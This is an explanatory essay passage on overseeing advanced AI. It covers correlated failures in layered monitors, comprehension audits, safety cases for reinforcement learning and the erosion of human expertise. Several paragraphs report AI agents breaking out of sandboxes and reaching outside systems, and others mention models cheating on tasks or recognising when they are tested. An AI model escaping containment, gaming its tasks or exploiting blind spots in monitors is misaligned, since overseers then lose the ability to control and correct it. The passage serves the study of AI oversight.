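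The table also assumes that every check examines every case. If a fast probe decides which replies a slower check will see, the slower check cannot catch anything the probe missed. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of failures would together catch 81% in this arrangement, compared with 99% if both saw everything. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system of this type, in which classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The system adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors, and sending everything to the investigators would presumably add far more.

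A concept that nobody grasps is likely to make several checks fail for the same reason. Suppose a network that designs drugs chooses a molecule because of a property unknown to chemistry, and this property also harms patients many years later. Engineers cannot write the property into a specification. Researchers cannot train a probe to detect it, because they have no labelled examples. A natural language autoencoder has to describe it in existing words and may describe something else. An AI reviewer that learned about danger from human texts may miss it. These methods work very differently, but they all rely on human ideas of what counts as dangerous.

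Overseers can measure how much their checks overlap by planting 1,000 failures and counting how many get past all three checks. About one should get through if the checks are independent, and about 50 in the example with a shared weakness. But people cannot plant failures that depend on a concept they lack, so the checks could look independent when they are not.

A good set of layers should include some safeguards that require people to recognise very little. Cutting a model off from the internet blocks a leak whatever the model's reason for attempting it, and following patients for long enough could reveal the harm from the drug.

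Barriers that confine a model can still fail, because engineers have to think of the ways out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that the company should not rely only on sandboxing, which isolates a model from other computers. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured network. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

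Neither escape seems to have required a concept that people lack. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also treats such an escape as mainly a security engineering problem, though it warns that human concepts might not be enough for a far more capable system. At present, layered checks are probably more likely to fail for ordinary reasons than because a system uses concepts that people lack.

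### Requiring people to understand the work

The opposite policy is to stop work that people no longer understand. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a version of this for AI companies, where AI already writes most of the new code. They expect the amount of AI-written work to overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece is too difficult for experts.

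In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it, perhaps for 90 minutes. Those people get little notice. They may use software to find and display their work, but not AI to analyse it or write their answers. The auditors judge whether the group understood the work when it approved it. Because the group answers together, each important aspect needs to be understood by only one member.

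| Aspect of the work | What the group must show |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, research process | Thorough understanding |
| Main findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate care |
| Inside of the model, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry generally knows |

The last row means a team could pass without knowing any of the concepts its model uses. Bodkin and colleagues accept this because nobody could meet a stricter standard. The audits would help people keep track of how a model was made, including the data and rewards that shaped it, but would leave a gap between people's concepts and the model's.

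A pass allows the work to continue but does not certify that it is safe. Smaller gaps in understanding lead to a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing them. After a failure, the company must hold back every release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until the team fixes the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal, and managers may not punish individuals for a failure.

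Bodkin and colleagues expect the extra work to be modest, because auditors check only a sample. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Seventeen 90-minute meetings take about 25 hours, but the auditors would need much longer to prepare, since they have to understand the work themselves.

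Audits that are likely to find at least one failure can still miss most of them. If 50 of 1,000 contributions would fail, 90 random audits would probably find about four or five, and the other 45 or so would go ahead. Auditors could find more by focusing on work that seems to have received little human attention.

The larger burden may be the time it takes to understand the work in the first place. In a small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), seven sessions of work with AI ended with the person understanding the result. The work in those sessions was on average only 23% complete, and five of the seven people were experts. Seven sessions are far too few to estimate how much time understanding takes, but they suggest why people with a deadline might skip it.

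Bodkin and colleagues concede that nobody has tried comprehension audits and that their grading rules need refinement. Few organisations could carry out the audits, and most of these depend on AI companies for access. Secret projects might also escape the audits. They say the proposal offers an early warning and a brake, but does not make automated AI research safe.

Their evidence that human attention is declining is suggestive but indirect. They counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in public AI projects. By June 2026, the rate for changes with signs of AI use had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level, but the rate for changes with no such signs had also fallen, to 46%. A reviewer may also understand code without commenting on it.

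### The price of refusing

Strictly refusing to use anything people cannot follow would mean giving up valuable results. It would have ruled out metformin, for example. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers cases in which research should skip understanding because a faster result would save many lives. It treats a verified finding that nobody understands as only potential progress, held in something like an archive of correct results until people can explain it, criticise it and build on it. The paper recommends that researchers state whether any human can explain why an AI's result holds, and that they work hardest to understand the findings that would do the most harm if they failed.

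This compromise is sensible for a theorem, which can stay in an archive until people understand it, but a model in use keeps acting in the meantime. Refusal is most reasonable when a mistake would be irreversible and people have no independent way to check the results, because then they cannot be sure of the benefits either.

Refusal could also favour less careful developers, since a company that stops after a failed audit could fall behind one that never holds audits. Bodkin and colleagues accept that competition could lead companies to weaken the audits, and they think the strongest remedy would be rules that bind every company. They add that companies also face pressure to be safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

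InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a system that does what they intend if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Shared standards would let companies keep developing stronger models without putting the more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

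The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Its main measure is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether people share a model's concepts. But for the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which is closer to what an overseer needs to know.

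### Safety cases for training

In 2026 OpenAI mostly continued to develop models it did not fully understand, but it sometimes paused to gather more evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and restored limited access. In August it held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

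On 28 September OpenAI proposed a more systematic approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any company continues a reinforcement learning run with its most capable models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.

Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which other safety-critical industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, control measures would prevent it, it could but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it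 safe. A developer could make any of these arguments without explaining the model's concepts. The last one relies on AI explainers, so their shared errors could undermine it.

OpenAI's guidelines cover the model's behaviour, its containment and its monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat on their tasks, and should track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should also repeatedly attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep unalterable records of what agents do. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of the finished model.

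IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and that each could veto the training run. This protects against commercial pressure, because one unconvinced manager is enough to stop the run. It protects much less against a danger that the safety case leaves out, since all the managers read the same document.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. During training it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, because it cannot yet fully trust the model's alignment.

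These layers may share a weakness. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. The company already has its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. This test is demanding, but it would not reveal a weakness that all the models overlook.

Developers could at least record in a safety case what nobody understands about the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* raises the possibility that it is useful to know when a system can't be understood. Suppose a model stops cheating after extra training and nobody knows why. If the safety case includes this, reviewers can ask for tighter containment instead of treating the improvement as proof that the model is safe.

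### Losing the ability to judge

Layered checks, audits and safety cases all need people who can judge them. Park warns that the United States is losing such people in mathematics. "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity", he writes. People can store proofs, but they keep the capacity to judge them only by training successors. Similarly, nobody could become a heart surgeon by watching recordings of operations.

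Park's best example is a small network that interpretability researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock. They found that the network used Fourier analysis, a branch of mathematics, to turn addition into rotation around a circle. They could understand this mechanism only because they already knew the mathematics. If fewer people learn such subjects, researchers will be able to interpret less of what networks compute, even if the networks do not change.

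He reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. He blames budget cuts, restructuring, and the idea that nobody needs to pay people for work that machines can do. These figures show that fewer people are being trained, but not how much AI contributed to the decline.

Bodkin and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Shen and Tamkin (2026), who ran randomised experiments with software developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' ability to understand concepts, read code and find errors, and on average it did not make them significantly faster. Because the developers were learning something new, the experiments do not show that experts lose skills they already have.

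Professional Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared. They had to play without a program, which gave them a strong reason to learn. People who approve AI-written code may never have to write or explain it. A comprehension audit would give them a reason to learn, since they would have to answer questions without AI help.

A decline in reviewers' skill could also look like an improvement in the AI system. Suppose a system makes 100 serious mistakes every year, and reviewers catch and report 80 of them. If less skilled reviewers catch and report only 20 some years later, the system will seem four times as reliable although it has not improved. A company could detect the decline by planting known mistakes and counting how many its reviewers find without AI help.

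Park wants the government to pay for mathematical training and to set up public institutions with their own access to AI models, so that the people who judge these systems do not depend on the companies that build them. Training a mathematician takes years, so a country that waited for clear evidence of decline could not quickly reverse it. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and West express similar urgency in the title of their 2026 *Science* article, *A Narrowing Window to Understand AI*.

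A loss of human competence would weaken several checks at once, because people write the specifications, label the examples that train probes, question the teams in an audit and decide how to respond to alarms. Failures that one check would once have caught might then get past every check.
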